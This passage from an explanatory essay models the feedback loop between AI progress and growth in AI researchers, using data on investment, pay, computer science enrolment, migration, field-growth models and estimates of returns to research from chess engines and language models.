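Suppose an analyst has two reliable and perfectly smooth series, in which researcher numbers grow by 22.7% a year (g_L) and efficiency by 31.8% (g_A). Dividing g_A by g_L gives an r of 1.4, but the series don't determine η. AI progress causes η × g_A of the growth in researchers, so its share of that growth is η × g_A / g_L, or rη, which is the loop strength. Under steady growth, then, the analyst can't calculate the loop strength without knowing how much of the growth in researchers AI progress caused, and the two series don't show this. All three cases below produce identical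 curves.

| Outside growth in researchers (m) | Recruitment response (η) | Loop strength | Extra researcher growth from one more point of outside growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7% | 0 | 0 | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.56 | 2.3 points |
| 2.3% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 10 points |

The difference matters for any plan to change the number of researchers. In the top row, a government that pays for one more percentage point of growth gets one point. In the bottom row it eventually gets ten, because each group of recruits attracts another group nearly as large. If outside growth stopped, progress would slow far more abruptly in the top row than in the bottom one. More years of equally smooth data wouldn't help tell these cases apart, but an outside disturbance, such as a new visa rule, might.

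Accelerating curves can also be misleading. Suppose efficiency is growing by 14% a year and researcher numbers by 10% for outside reasons, and AI then becomes useful enough to attract people, so that η goes from 0 to 0.4. Growth in efficiency starts rising towards 32%. With λ still at 0.7, an adaptation of Jones's formula for the speed of such transitions implies that growth would take about 17 years to get halfway there. An observer would see progress speed up year after year, even though outside growth had not changed and the loop strength was only 0.56. To tell this apart from self-sustaining acceleration, the observer would have to know whether growth was approaching a limit, which is hard to judge from the early part of a curve.

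Errors in counting researchers do less harm if an analyst uses the same count throughout. If the number of papers always grows twice as fast as the number of researchers, counting papers instead of people halves the measured r and doubles the measured η, so the two errors cancel in the loop strength. They may not cancel if the analyst takes r from one source and η from another. In the worked example, combining an r based on people (1.4) with an η based on papers (0.8) would give a loop strength of 1.12 instead of 0.56, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the loop could sustain acceleration by itself. This mistake is easy to make because published growth rates for AI differ by a factor of about 13 depending on the proxy.

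### The supply of people is finite

The formula L = e^(mt) × A^η places no limit on the number of researchers, but in reality that number is limited. Romer held the stock of trained people fixed largely for mathematical convenience, and added that even in a more complicated model it would ultimately have to approach an upper bound. Jones similarly notes that the share of the workforce doing research can rise for a long time but can't exceed 100%.

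Growth of 23% a year would reach such limits fairly soon. Jones cites OECD figures that imply that the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers across all subjects. If 500,000 worked on AI and their number grew at that rate, the field would need all 10 million in about 13 years. Research employment in the OECD countries, China and Russia grew by only 3% a year between 2003 and 2018. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) put the growth of total global research effort at less than 5% a year. The number of AI researchers can grow much faster than that only while the field draws people from elsewhere.

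Once the pool ran out, η would fall towards zero however capable AI became, because there would be nobody left to attract. Researcher numbers could then grow only as fast as the whole research workforce. At 3% a year and with an r of 1.4, efficiency would eventually grow by 4.2% a year, doubling every 16 or 17 years instead of every two. A human-only loop with a strength above 1 could therefore accelerate progress for a while, but not indefinitely. AI systems that do research themselves could remove this particular limit.

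Growth from such a temporary source can look permanent for decades. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s. By Jones's rough accounting, only 0.3 points of this came from population growth, which can continue indefinitely in his model. Another 0.7 points came from a rising share of people working in research, and most of the rest from longer schooling, more people in work and better use of talent. These other sources must all eventually level off. A steady trend in AI efficiency could similarly depend on a recruitment boom that has to end.

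The world is nonetheless a long way from running out of potential researchers. Only one or two people in every thousand do research, and Jones thinks the global number could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. He also sees women as a source of more researchers, since they made up less than 12% of US inventors in 2016. AI researchers are only some of the world's 10 million researchers, so the field could probably keep growing quickly for years before it reached a hard limit on numbers.

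The quality of recruits may become a constraint earlier. Erdil and colleagues note that the next researcher to join may be less productive than the average existing one. If so, doubling the staff would not double research effort. Better training could compensate for a while. But Jones argues that education is unlikely to replace growth in numbers, because 20 years of schooling makes each generation of researchers more productive by about the same amount, whereas exponential growth would require every generation to improve on the last.

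Progress can also stop attracting more researchers while there are still plenty of people to recruit. Human population growth, Forethought's example of an accelerating loop, has been slowing in high- and middle-income countries since at least 1965 even though farming kept improving, and many families now have fewer than two children. By analogy, AI research methods could keep improving after students and investors stop responding.

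If the number of researchers shrank, the law would imply an upper limit on efficiency. Jones derives this limit for a declining population, and the same formula applies to a field. If λ is 0.7, β is 0.5 and efficiency is growing by 32% a year when the workforce starts shrinking by 5% a year, efficiency would never rise more than about 31-fold from that point.

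## Does progress in AI bring more people into the field?

Better AI can attract people to the field because research jobs pay more, more students choose to study AI, or researchers pass on their enthusiasm to colleagues. It can also deter people who expect AI to do the work they would be training for. The recruitment response, η, is the net effect of these influences, so it could be negative.

### Money and pay

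Global corporate investment in AI, which includes mergers and share offerings as well as new funding, reached $581.7 billion in 2025, 130% more than in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. But investment has not followed progress in AI very closely. It fell 44%, from $360.7 billion in 2021 to $201.0 billion in 2023, even though OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. Rising interest rates probably mattered more to investors. A good part of the money that pays for recruitment therefore belongs in m, the growth that would happen without algorithmic progress.

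Extra money for salaries can raise the pay of existing researchers instead of adding new ones. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, and higher pay does little to increase the number of trained people, so much of any increase in spending ends up as higher wages. Goolsbee calculated that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. Higher wages also make research more expensive for firms that receive no public money, so they do less of it.

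When the salary budget grows, the split between higher pay and more researchers depends on how strongly people respond to pay. Suppose 1% higher pay brings in ε% more researchers. The salary budget is pay times headcount, so doubling it multiplies the number of researchers by 2^(ε/(1+ε)) and their pay by 2^(1/(1+ε)). The values of ε below are illustrative.

| Response to pay (ε) | Researchers after the budget doubles | Pay after the budget doubles |
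|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +12% | +78% |
| 1 | +41% | +41% |
| 3 | +68% | +19% |

*Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2016) explains that higher pay probably brings in few extra scientists and engineers at first, because new ones must earn a degree, but many more over a longer period. If so, a boom would start near the top row of the table and move towards the bottom row over several years.

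Companies rarely publish what they pay individual AI researchers, but some deals give a rough idea. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that made AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license its technology. The same month Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI researchers, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. These sums aren't salaries, since the money was also for technology and hoped-for profits, but they are hard to explain unless experienced people were very scarce. Neither deal added a researcher to the field, and much of the two- to threefold annual growth in staff at the leading AI companies may also have come from other employers.

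### The wait for trained researchers

The delay between higher pay and more graduates can produce cycles. Kuehn and Salzman explain that when demand for engineers rises, pay can climb considerably before new graduates arrive, because engineers need a long and highly prescribed education and firms can't easily find substitutes for their skills. The National Academies' *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) credits Richard Freeman's 1976 work with the standard account, the "cobweb" model. Students enrol when pay is high, then graduate at about the same time, which pushes pay down. Fewer students then enrol, and this leads to a shortage.

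In its simplest form the model treats each graduating class as the whole supply of workers. If pay is w% above normal today, it will differ from normal by the following percentage one training period later:

−(ε/δ) × w

Here ε is the percentage rise in enrolment for each 1% of extra pay, and δ is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by 1%. If ε is 0.8 and δ is 1, pay that is 20% above normal leads to pay 16% below normal when the class graduates, then 12.8% above normal when the next class does. If ε is greater than δ, the swings grow instead of fading.

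The simple cobweb model assumes that students expect today's pay to last. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that US engineering enrolment was remarkably sensitive to career prospects, but that a model in which students partly forecast future demand fitted the data reasonably well. An earlier version compared several kinds of expectation, including one based only on current wages, and concluded, according to the National Academies, that engineers' expectations appear to be forward-looking. Supply should then be less volatile than in the simple model, because students who foresee a glut stay away. Ryoo and Rosen also argue against subsidising technical training ahead of demand, unless policymakers have better information about the future market than the students and employers in it.

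If AI students look ahead in the same way, η depends on what they think AI will be able to do when they graduate. After seeing an impressive new system, one student might expect AI research to be well paid in 2032, while another might expect it to be automated by then.

### What students are doing

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers computing departments that award doctorates in the United States and Canada. The figures below compare 2025 with 2024 in the departments that respond every year.

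| Computer science | New students | Degrees awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | −12.9% | +12.8% |
| Master's | −10.3% | −2.8% |
| Doctoral | −15.0% | +16.1% |

Students finish doctorates several years after admission, so the rise in doctorates reflects the large classes of the early 2020s rather than current admissions. In 2025, doctoral departments in the fixed group awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates, up from 897 in 2020, but admitted 1,446 new doctoral students, down from a peak of 1,714 in 2021. The Computing Research Association expects this decline to reduce the number of doctorates in the early 2030s.

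Across computer science, computer engineering and information programmes combined, however, the number of new bachelor's students rose by 1.2%, so some who would once have chosen computer science may have picked a related subject. But the National Student Clearinghouse, cited in Built In's *The Computer Science Degree is Losing Its Luster*, found that national enrolment in computing at four-year universities fell by 8.1% in 2025–26, more than in any other field, and that enrolment in computer science fell by 11.2%.

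Fear of AI may be one reason fewer students are choosing computer science. Stanford HAI reports that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, and Lynch (2026) adds in *Inside the AI Index* that the number of older developers has grown. At Princeton, where the major has also declined, the head of department told Opperman (2025), in *Computer Science Majors Decline, Consistent with Nationwide Trends*, that he was a little annoyed by the perception that AI will take graduates' jobs, which he thinks doesn't quite match reality.

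A cobweb cycle, in which students respond to the current job market but graduate years later, could produce the same figures without any effect from AI. Departments in the survey awarded 48.5% more computer science bachelor's degrees in 2025 than five years earlier, so young developers faced far more competition for their first jobs. If this surplus of graduates caused the fall in enrolment, enrolment should recover once the smaller classes that entered in 2025 graduate, around 2029, and starting pay improves. If AI has permanently replaced junior work, enrolment should stay low even while experienced people remain scarce. One year's fall in enrolment is consistent with either explanation.

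Applications for doctorates have risen while admissions have fallen. International applications to the fixed group of departments rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419, according to the Computing Research Association. The total rose 78% in three years. Some of the increase may come from people applying to more departments each, and some from graduates who couldn't find a job. But departments make roughly one offer for every eight applications, so a shortage of people who want to do research in computing seems unlikely.

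The limit seems to be the number of doctoral places. The number of tenure-track professors in the fixed group of departments fell at every rank in 2025, by 6.6% among assistant professors and 5.4% among full professors. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor, so at that rate losing 100 professors would eventually mean about 45 fewer doctorates a year. Some of those who left surely retired, but any who joined AI companies added to research in the short run and left fewer people to train the next generation. The same applies to new graduates who join companies. Industry hired 61.4% of new computing doctorates with known jobs in 2025, up from 54.8% a year earlier, while the academic share fell from 40.1% to 33.1%.

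Not every AI researcher needs a doctorate, so a shortage of doctoral places matters less than it otherwise would. In Stanford HAI's data on leading AI authors and inventors, 42% of those in the United States have a doctorate, and 34% have a master's degree as their highest qualification. Companies can also retrain physicists, mathematicians and software engineers in much less time than a doctorate takes. But the master's route has also narrowed. Total enrolment in computer science master's programmes fell by about 26% in 2025, which the Computing Research Association attributes to lower admissions, the graduation of the large 2021–2022 classes, and problems with visas and immigration.

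Employers' demand for AI skills is still growing. AI hiring in the United States grew about 9% faster than overall hiring in 2025, according to LinkedIn data in Stanford HAI's report, and the share of LinkedIn members with AI skills has risen by at least 75% since 2019 in every country in the sample. Most of these people probably use AI rather than improve it. The skills growing fastest in US job advertisements include Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants out of existing models. These jobs employ people who might otherwise have gone into research, so growing demand for AI skills could even lower η.

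### Are researchers still moving to the United States?

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year. It defines this number as net flow, arrivals minus departures, so the drop in arrivals may be much smaller. For example, if 1,000 people arrive and 700 leave in one year, and 880 arrive and 820 leave the next, arrivals fall by 12% but net flow falls by 80%, from 300 to 60.

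The net flow of AI authors and inventors into the United States was 26.0 in 2025, down from a peak of 324.6 in 2022. If the percentages describe the same series, it was about 236 in 2017 and 130 in 2024. The 2025 figures for all the countries are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that they are monthly flows averaged over a year. If so, the United States gained about 312 people in 2025 and roughly 3,900 in 2022. It already had about 220,500 AI authors and inventors, so net immigration would have added around 0.1% to their number in 2025 and less than 2% in 2022.

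The data come from Zeki, a firm that has identified 658,000 people with a record of contributing to AI research, datasets or models. Its method, which Stanford HAI describes in an appendix, could make the latest fall look larger than it was:

- Zeki carries forward a person's last known country until their public profile changes. Someone who moved in 2025 but hasn't updated their profile still counts as living in the old country, so the most recent flows are probably too close to zero. India's large net outflow also shrank to 16.9 in 2025, which could mean either that fewer Indians left or that Zeki hasn't yet seen them leave.
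- The data cover 21 countries and exclude talent in China. The 21 net flows for 2025 add up to about four people over the whole year. That would be an odd coincidence unless Zeki recorded only moves among those countries, and in that case a researcher who went from Beijing or Tehran to California would never appear as an arrival.
- A doctoral student who arrived in 2025 and first publishes in 2027 may not yet be in the data at all.

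The 80% fall in one year is therefore less reliable than the fall since 2022, which is too large for late profile updates to explain easily. In LinkedIn's data, which cover a different population, the United States was still a net importer of AI talent in 2025, at 1.2 people per 10,000 members. International doctoral applications also nearly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of interest in American research. Obstacles to moving, or good jobs elsewhere for established researchers, would fit better.

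Migration between countries doesn't directly change η, because a researcher who stays in Bangalore instead of moving to San Francisco still counts toward the world total. It can affect progress by changing researchers' access to computing power, colleagues and training. International students made up 64% of new computer science doctoral students in the departments covered by the Taulbee survey in 2025. Among graduates of US computing doctoral programs with a known location, about 93% took their first job in the United States. A visa rule that kept international students out would reduce the number of researchers only if no other country had room to train them.

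### Fields that spread like infections

Researchers also recruit one another, and this can happen without any change in pay. In 1964 William Goffman and Vaun Newill proposed that an idea spreads through a scientific community much as a disease spreads through a population. The simplest model of this kind divides people into those who might catch the idea, those who have it and pass it on, and those who have stopped working on it. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, added a group for people in training, who have met the idea but not yet published on it:

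dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

S is the number of susceptible people, E the number in training, I the number of active researchers, R the number who have left, and N the total. The pool of potential recruits grows at rate Λ. An active researcher passes the idea on β times a year while nearly everyone is still susceptible. On average, training takes 1/κ years and a researcher stays active for 1/γ years. The parameter ρ allows repeated contact with active researchers to speed up training. An early researcher recruits β/γ others before leaving. Epidemiologists call this number R₀, and the field grows if it is above 1.

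Bettencourt and colleagues searched publication databases for six fields and fitted the model to the cumulative number of authors in each. They also measured how the number of new papers each year changed with the number of new authors.

| Field | R₀ | Training (years) | Active period (years) | New papers when new authors double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 times |
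| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.2 times |
| Prions and scrapie | 1.9 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.7 times |
| H5N1 influenza | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 times |
| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 2.0 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 times |

(The last figure for quantum computing applies only after the field reached about 1,000 new authors a year.)

A high R₀ doesn't by itself mean fast growth. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the model's growth rate g satisfies (g + κ)(g + γ) = βκ. With the fitted values, quantum computing initially grows by about 51% a year and carbon nanotubes by 43%, although each nanotube researcher recruits three times as many people. If training in quantum computing took five years instead of 2.4, its growth would drop to about 31% with the same R₀. Good courses, open code, or anything else that shortens the path into AI research could therefore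 speed up recruitment.

The model's close fit to all six fields is weaker evidence for contagion than it looks, because cumulative counts can never fall and a model with nine adjustable numbers can follow many smooth rising curves. The number of authors on cosmological inflation grew almost linearly for over 20 years, and the model matched that too, by letting the pool of potential recruits grow by 7% a year. Bettencourt and colleagues say that better data would be needed to tell whether a field grows because its pool expands or because it converts more of an existing pool. Their earlier paper on the spread of a technique in physics, *The power of a good idea* (2006), said that few models of this type had ever been tested against real data. The analogy with epidemics also has limits. Daley and Kendall, in *Epidemics and Rumours*, replied to Goffman and Newill that rumours need not spread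 like an epidemic, because the result depends on how one assumes that spreading starts and stops. For example, a researcher may leave a topic because too many colleagues have joined it, whereas a patient doesn't recover faster because others are ill.

Contagion would also be a different loop from the one through AI progress. In these equations, the number of people who join depends on the number of active researchers and not on the quality of the methods, so a field could double its conference attendance without improving any faster. Because the formula L = e^(mt) × A^η has no term for researchers who attract researchers, this growth would be counted in m. An analyst who saw a field growing quickly during a period of progress could easily mistake contagion for a high η.

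Two of the six cases suggest that results affect recruitment. Cosmic strings and cosmological inflation were rival explanations of structure in the universe, and about 15% of the authors published on both. When new measurements favoured inflation, it gained authors faster and fewer newcomers took up cosmic strings. Quantum computing attracted few people for two decades, then grew quickly around the time of the first important algorithms in the mid-1990s. In the best fit, though, the pool of recruits starts to grow in 1990, before those algorithms existed. Outside events mattered in other cases, as bird flu outbreaks drove research on H5N1 and work on prions slowed after funding dried up.

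### Why exponential growth has to stop

Derek de Solla Price argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that growth in science follows an S-shaped curve, with a burst of exponential growth followed by saturation. The number of scientists had been growing faster than the population, which could not continue indefinitely. The standard equation for such a curve is:

dL/dt = gL × (1 − L/K)

K is the largest number of researchers the world can support, and g is the rate at which the field would grow with no limit. The actual growth rate is g multiplied by the unused share of K. If g is 20% a year, the field grows by 19% a year when it has reached 5% of K, by 10% at half of K, and by almost nothing near K.

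The early part of this curve looks nearly identical to exponential growth, so K is very hard to estimate in advance. K can also change. If it depends on the number of talented people in the world, AI research is probably far below it. If it depends on funded doctoral places, the Taulbee figures suggest that North American computing departments may already have reached a local limit, despite having more applicants than places. The slower growth in NeurIPS attendance since 2019 would also fit an S-curve, but the surge at ICML in 2026 would not.

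### The boom and bust of the 1980s

Recruitment into AI has declined before. In the early 1980s companies became enthusiastic about expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. Attendance at AAAI and IJCAI, then the main AI conferences, rose and peaked in the mid-1980s. But expert systems proved expensive to maintain and unreliable outside narrow tasks. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, funders lost interest, and attendance fell for years. Researchers call this period an AI winter.

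A loop driven by efficiency alone can't explain the bust. If η is positive, researcher numbers in the formula L = e^(mt) × A^η can fall only if A falls or m is negative. Researchers still knew how to build AI systems in 1987, so A didn't fall, and in this formula the decline can only come from a negative m. People's expectations of what AI would soon be able to do had changed, and so had the funding that depended on them. Expectations probably drove much of the boom too. Estimating η in 1985 by comparing conference attendance with progress in AI would have given a value that was much too high.

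The attendance figures probably exaggerate both the rise and the fall in researcher numbers, because many people came to these meetings to buy or sell commercial systems, and their leaving would not mean fewer researchers. NeurIPS, which first met in 1987, stayed at about 150 papers a year through most of the 1990s, while machine learning methods kept improving. That suggests an η close to zero for the period, though the conference may have had room for only that many papers.

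AI is much more widely used in the present boom than it was in the last one. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch, according to Stanford HAI. A sudden loss of interest therefore seems less likely, but investors already cut their spending by 44% once this decade, while AI was improving quickly.

### How large is the recruitment response?

The growth figures set an upper limit on η. Rearranging the equation for growth in researcher numbers gives η = (g_L − m) / g_A. If outside growth, m, is zero or positive, η is at most g_L / g_A, which is the doubling time of efficiency divided by the doubling time of researcher numbers. The table assumes that efficiency doubles every nine months.

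| Measure of people | Period | Doubling time (years) | Highest possible η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total staff, leading AI companies | 2023–2025 | 0.6–1.0 | 0.75–1.2 |
| Applications for computing doctorates | 2022–2025 | 3.6 | 0.21 |
| NeurIPS attendance | 2019–2025 | 5.9 | 0.13 |
| AI publications | 2013–2024 | 8.2 | 0.09 |
| Computer science doctorates awarded | 2020–2025 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| New computer science doctoral students | 2020–2025 | 21 | 0.04 |

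If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, every ceiling in the table is 60% lower. But η could exceed these figures if m is negative, for instance because governments have cut research funding or tightened visa rules. The long training lag matters too, since many people who will respond to recent progress in AI haven't finished their studies.

The staff figure is the least useful guide to the field as a whole because it includes people hired from other employers. Judging by the other rows, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency brings in at most about 0.2% more people, and probably less than 0.1%, because some of the growth surely came from investment that would have arrived anyway. The effect is probably positive over a decade or so but close to zero over a year or two, when extra money mostly raises pay and the number of training places barely changes.

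A small η alone does not make the loop weak, because slow-growing proxies for researcher numbers give a low η but also a high r, and the two effects cancel out. The strength of the loop depends on the share of growth in researcher numbers that AI progress caused. The swings in investment since 2021, the bust of the 1980s and the shortage of doctoral places are reasons to think this share is well below 100%, but none gives a precise figure.

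AI progress could also start to deter newcomers while still attracting experienced researchers. Companies would then bid more and more for experienced researchers while the people who might have replaced them chose other careers. The number of researchers would take years to reflect this, because today's smaller classes of undergraduates would not finish doctorates until the mid-2030s.

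## Do more researchers produce faster algorithmic progress?

Even if better AI draws more people into the field, they must make AI improve faster to create a feedback loop. The size of that effect is the returns to research, r, which economists usually estimate from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. Published growth rates for efficiency differ several-fold, and the rate for effort depends heavily on whom economists count.

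### How fast do AI methods improve?

Language models first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text (pre-training), then learn to follow instructions or reason through a problem before answering (post-training). Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the compute pre-training needs for a given result about threefold each year. Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, published with Epoch AI in 2026, also covers post-training. Because the two figures measure different things, the gap between them doesn't show that progress sped up, although Ho thinks it may have.

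The simplest way to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it in successive years, and see how fast their training compute falls. Few models perform at the same level, so the trend line often runs through only a handful of points. One such line gave an improvement of 30,000-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* instead fits a statistical model that relates capability to compute and release date. Capability rose by 0.297 units a year at a fixed amount of compute, and by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.72). A year of better methods therefore had the same effect as a roughly sixfold increase in compute (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9). Across three families of models, the estimate ranged from 1 (no progress) to 50, and a calculation that used only the models with the best methods of their time gave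 about ninefold.

Ho acknowledges weaknesses in these figures, including his own. His 2024 estimate assumed that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Companies also rarely disclose how much compute they use, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimates for models released since 2024 uncertain.

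Some of the measured progress may come from computing power that researchers didn't count. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and used about 3% of the training compute. A researcher who counts only the small model's training would record a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency and miss the compute used to train the large one.

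Comparing models helps narrow the range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are, which is one reason he attributes so much of the progress to better training data.

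Algorithmic progress can also be measured by the cost of running a finished model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the prices of openly available models to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for better hardware, that amount fell about 3.2-fold a year. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates of r for AI use training efficiency, and that nobody knows whether the returns to research are the same on both measures.

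The disagreement strongly affects estimates of whether automated AI research could sustain its own acceleration. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations of this question and found that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, while learning all five other inputs together would remove 24%.

### The chess engine

The best data on research effort and software progress come from outside mainstream AI. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved continuously, and its developers keep unusually complete records. Erdil and colleagues used these records to estimate r in four steps.

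1. They measured efficiency. Stockfish's developers record how many Elo points, the standard unit of chess strength, the program gains over time. A chess program also gains Elo if it has more time to think, so one kind of gain converts into the other. An improvement of E points is worth e^(E/143) times as much computing power, which makes about 99 points equal to a doubling.
2. They measured effort by the number of tests that Stockfish's testing network completes each day. Developers submit proposed changes to this network, which tries them out.
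3. They fitted the law of idea production to 255 observations of efficiency, with random variation added. The fit allowed for sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.
4. They checked whether effort mattered at all by comparing this fit with one in which λ was zero. The data favoured the version with effort (p = 0.004). When they fitted both versions to the first 80% of the record and used them to predict the rest, the version with effort gave the later data a likelihood about 16 times as high.

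The fitted values were 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. At these values, doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency would slow it by about 28%. The same test for an effect of research effort failed on the US productivity data, so chess is the stronger of the two cases.

A simpler calculation divides the 55% annual growth in efficiency by the 23% annual growth in tests, which gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This division is valid only once growth has settled at its long-run rate, and Stockfish was far from that. With the fitted values, 23% more tests each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. A year of 55% growth should be followed by one of about 47%, then by slower growth still, as the easier improvements run out. If AI is also in an early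 and unusually productive period, dividing its growth rates will overstate r in the same way.

The chess study doesn't count people. Its measure of effort would double if volunteers lent the network twice as many computers, even if no new developers joined. The result is closer to an estimate of the returns to experiments, and it would apply to people only if the number of tests per developer stayed constant. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the same work, gives the chess estimate more weight than the others because of the quality of its data.

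### Counting authors in four other fields

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four fields in which they could count researchers. Two belong to AI, namely computer vision and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The other two are older branches of computing. Satisfiability solvers check whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule for a given fleet. They measured effort by counting the different authors who published on each subject in OpenAlex.

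For each field they had only one figure for progress, an average growth rate over several years. One figure can't determine λ, β and the amount of random variation, so they used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. The starting range for r was wide, from 0.03 to 37, with a median of 1. The table shows the resulting estimates of r. The doubling times for authors follow from the paper's other figures.

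| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | r by simple division | r, median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.1 years | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.5 years | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Satisfiability solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

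Satisfiability solvers have by far the highest r, although they improved much more slowly than computer vision. Their r is high because the number of authors hardly grew. If that number had doubled every 1.1 years, as in computer vision, the same progress would have given an r of about 0.55. The progress figure is also rough, because it combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a published statement that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware.

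The vision count may have the opposite problem. It includes only papers that OpenAlex labels as both computer vision and deep learning, a combination that was rare in 2012. Narrow counts like this tend to grow fast, which lowers the estimate of r. The gap between satisfiability solvers and computer vision could easily come from how authors were counted rather than a real difference in returns to research.

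The estimates of λ are also a reason for caution. Their medians run from 1.3 for linear programming to 2.1 for satisfiability solvers. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, as if people never duplicated one another's work. But the ranges are wide and include much lower values (0.3 to 6.0 for vision), so a single growth rate probably gives some information about r and almost none about crowding.

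The measures of efficiency also differ. Reinforcement learning researchers counted the attempts a system needs to learn a task, while vision researchers counted training compute. A method that needs half as many attempts doesn't necessarily need half the compute, so the two values of r aren't strictly comparable, even though they are similar.

### Counting papers on language models

Late in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They counted papers on each subject instead of authors, reasoning that researchers who achieve more also publish more. Tadepalli lists their estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Their central estimate for reinforcement learning was also above 1.

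The value of r for language models relies on the 2024 estimate of threefold progress a year. Because r is roughly a ratio of growth rates, a higher or lower estimate of progress raises or lowers it. The table scales Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 in proportion and leaves the growth in papers unchanged.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency doubles every | r for language models |
|---|---|---|
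| 2-fold | 12 months | 1.2 |
| 3-fold (as in the original) | 7.6 months | 1.9 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 4.0 |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 6.7 |

Ho considers rates of progress from twofold to fiftyfold plausible, which gives values of r from about 1.2 to nearly 7. This range is wider than the one Ho and Whitfill gave for r, because they took the threefold rate as given. The higher rows shouldn't be taken too literally, since the tenfold rate includes recent gains from post-training and the paper counts cover earlier years. Ho thinks existing estimates of r are probably too high, because when methods help only at large scale, the estimates would attribute gains from chips to researchers.

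Ho and Whitfill raised several objections to their own estimates, the most serious being that ideas move between fields. For example, the transformer uses "residual connections", which let information skip layers of a network. That idea owes much to computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it.

The size of this error depends on how fast the neighbouring fields grow. If language papers double every year, relevant papers elsewhere double every eight years, and progress depends equally on both, then combined effort doubles about 0.56 times a year, the average of 1 and 1/8. An analyst who counted only language papers would have divided by 1 instead of 0.56, so the true r would be about 1.8 times the published one, or 3.4 instead of 1.9. Counting every computer vision paper would include too much, because most have no bearing on language models, and no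 obvious rule determines which to include.

Unpublished work distorts the count in the other direction. The leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and their staff numbers have grown faster than most paper counts. If their work drives progress, research effort has grown faster than paper counts indicate, and r is lower. Estimates that use company staff counts, including Tadepalli's central value of 1.07, avoid this error but leave out academic research.

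Growth in papers per researcher matters less. If the number of papers doubled every year while papers per researcher doubled over a decade, the number of researchers would still have grown about 90% as fast as the number of papers. Correcting for this would raise r by only about 11%.

Ho and Whitfill also assumed that progress was steady, because they had only an average rate and no yearly figures. In late 2024, companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering, which may have sped up progress. An average over the whole period would hide such a speedup, so an analyst couldn't tell whether it followed an influx of researchers.

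### Fifty years of papers and patents

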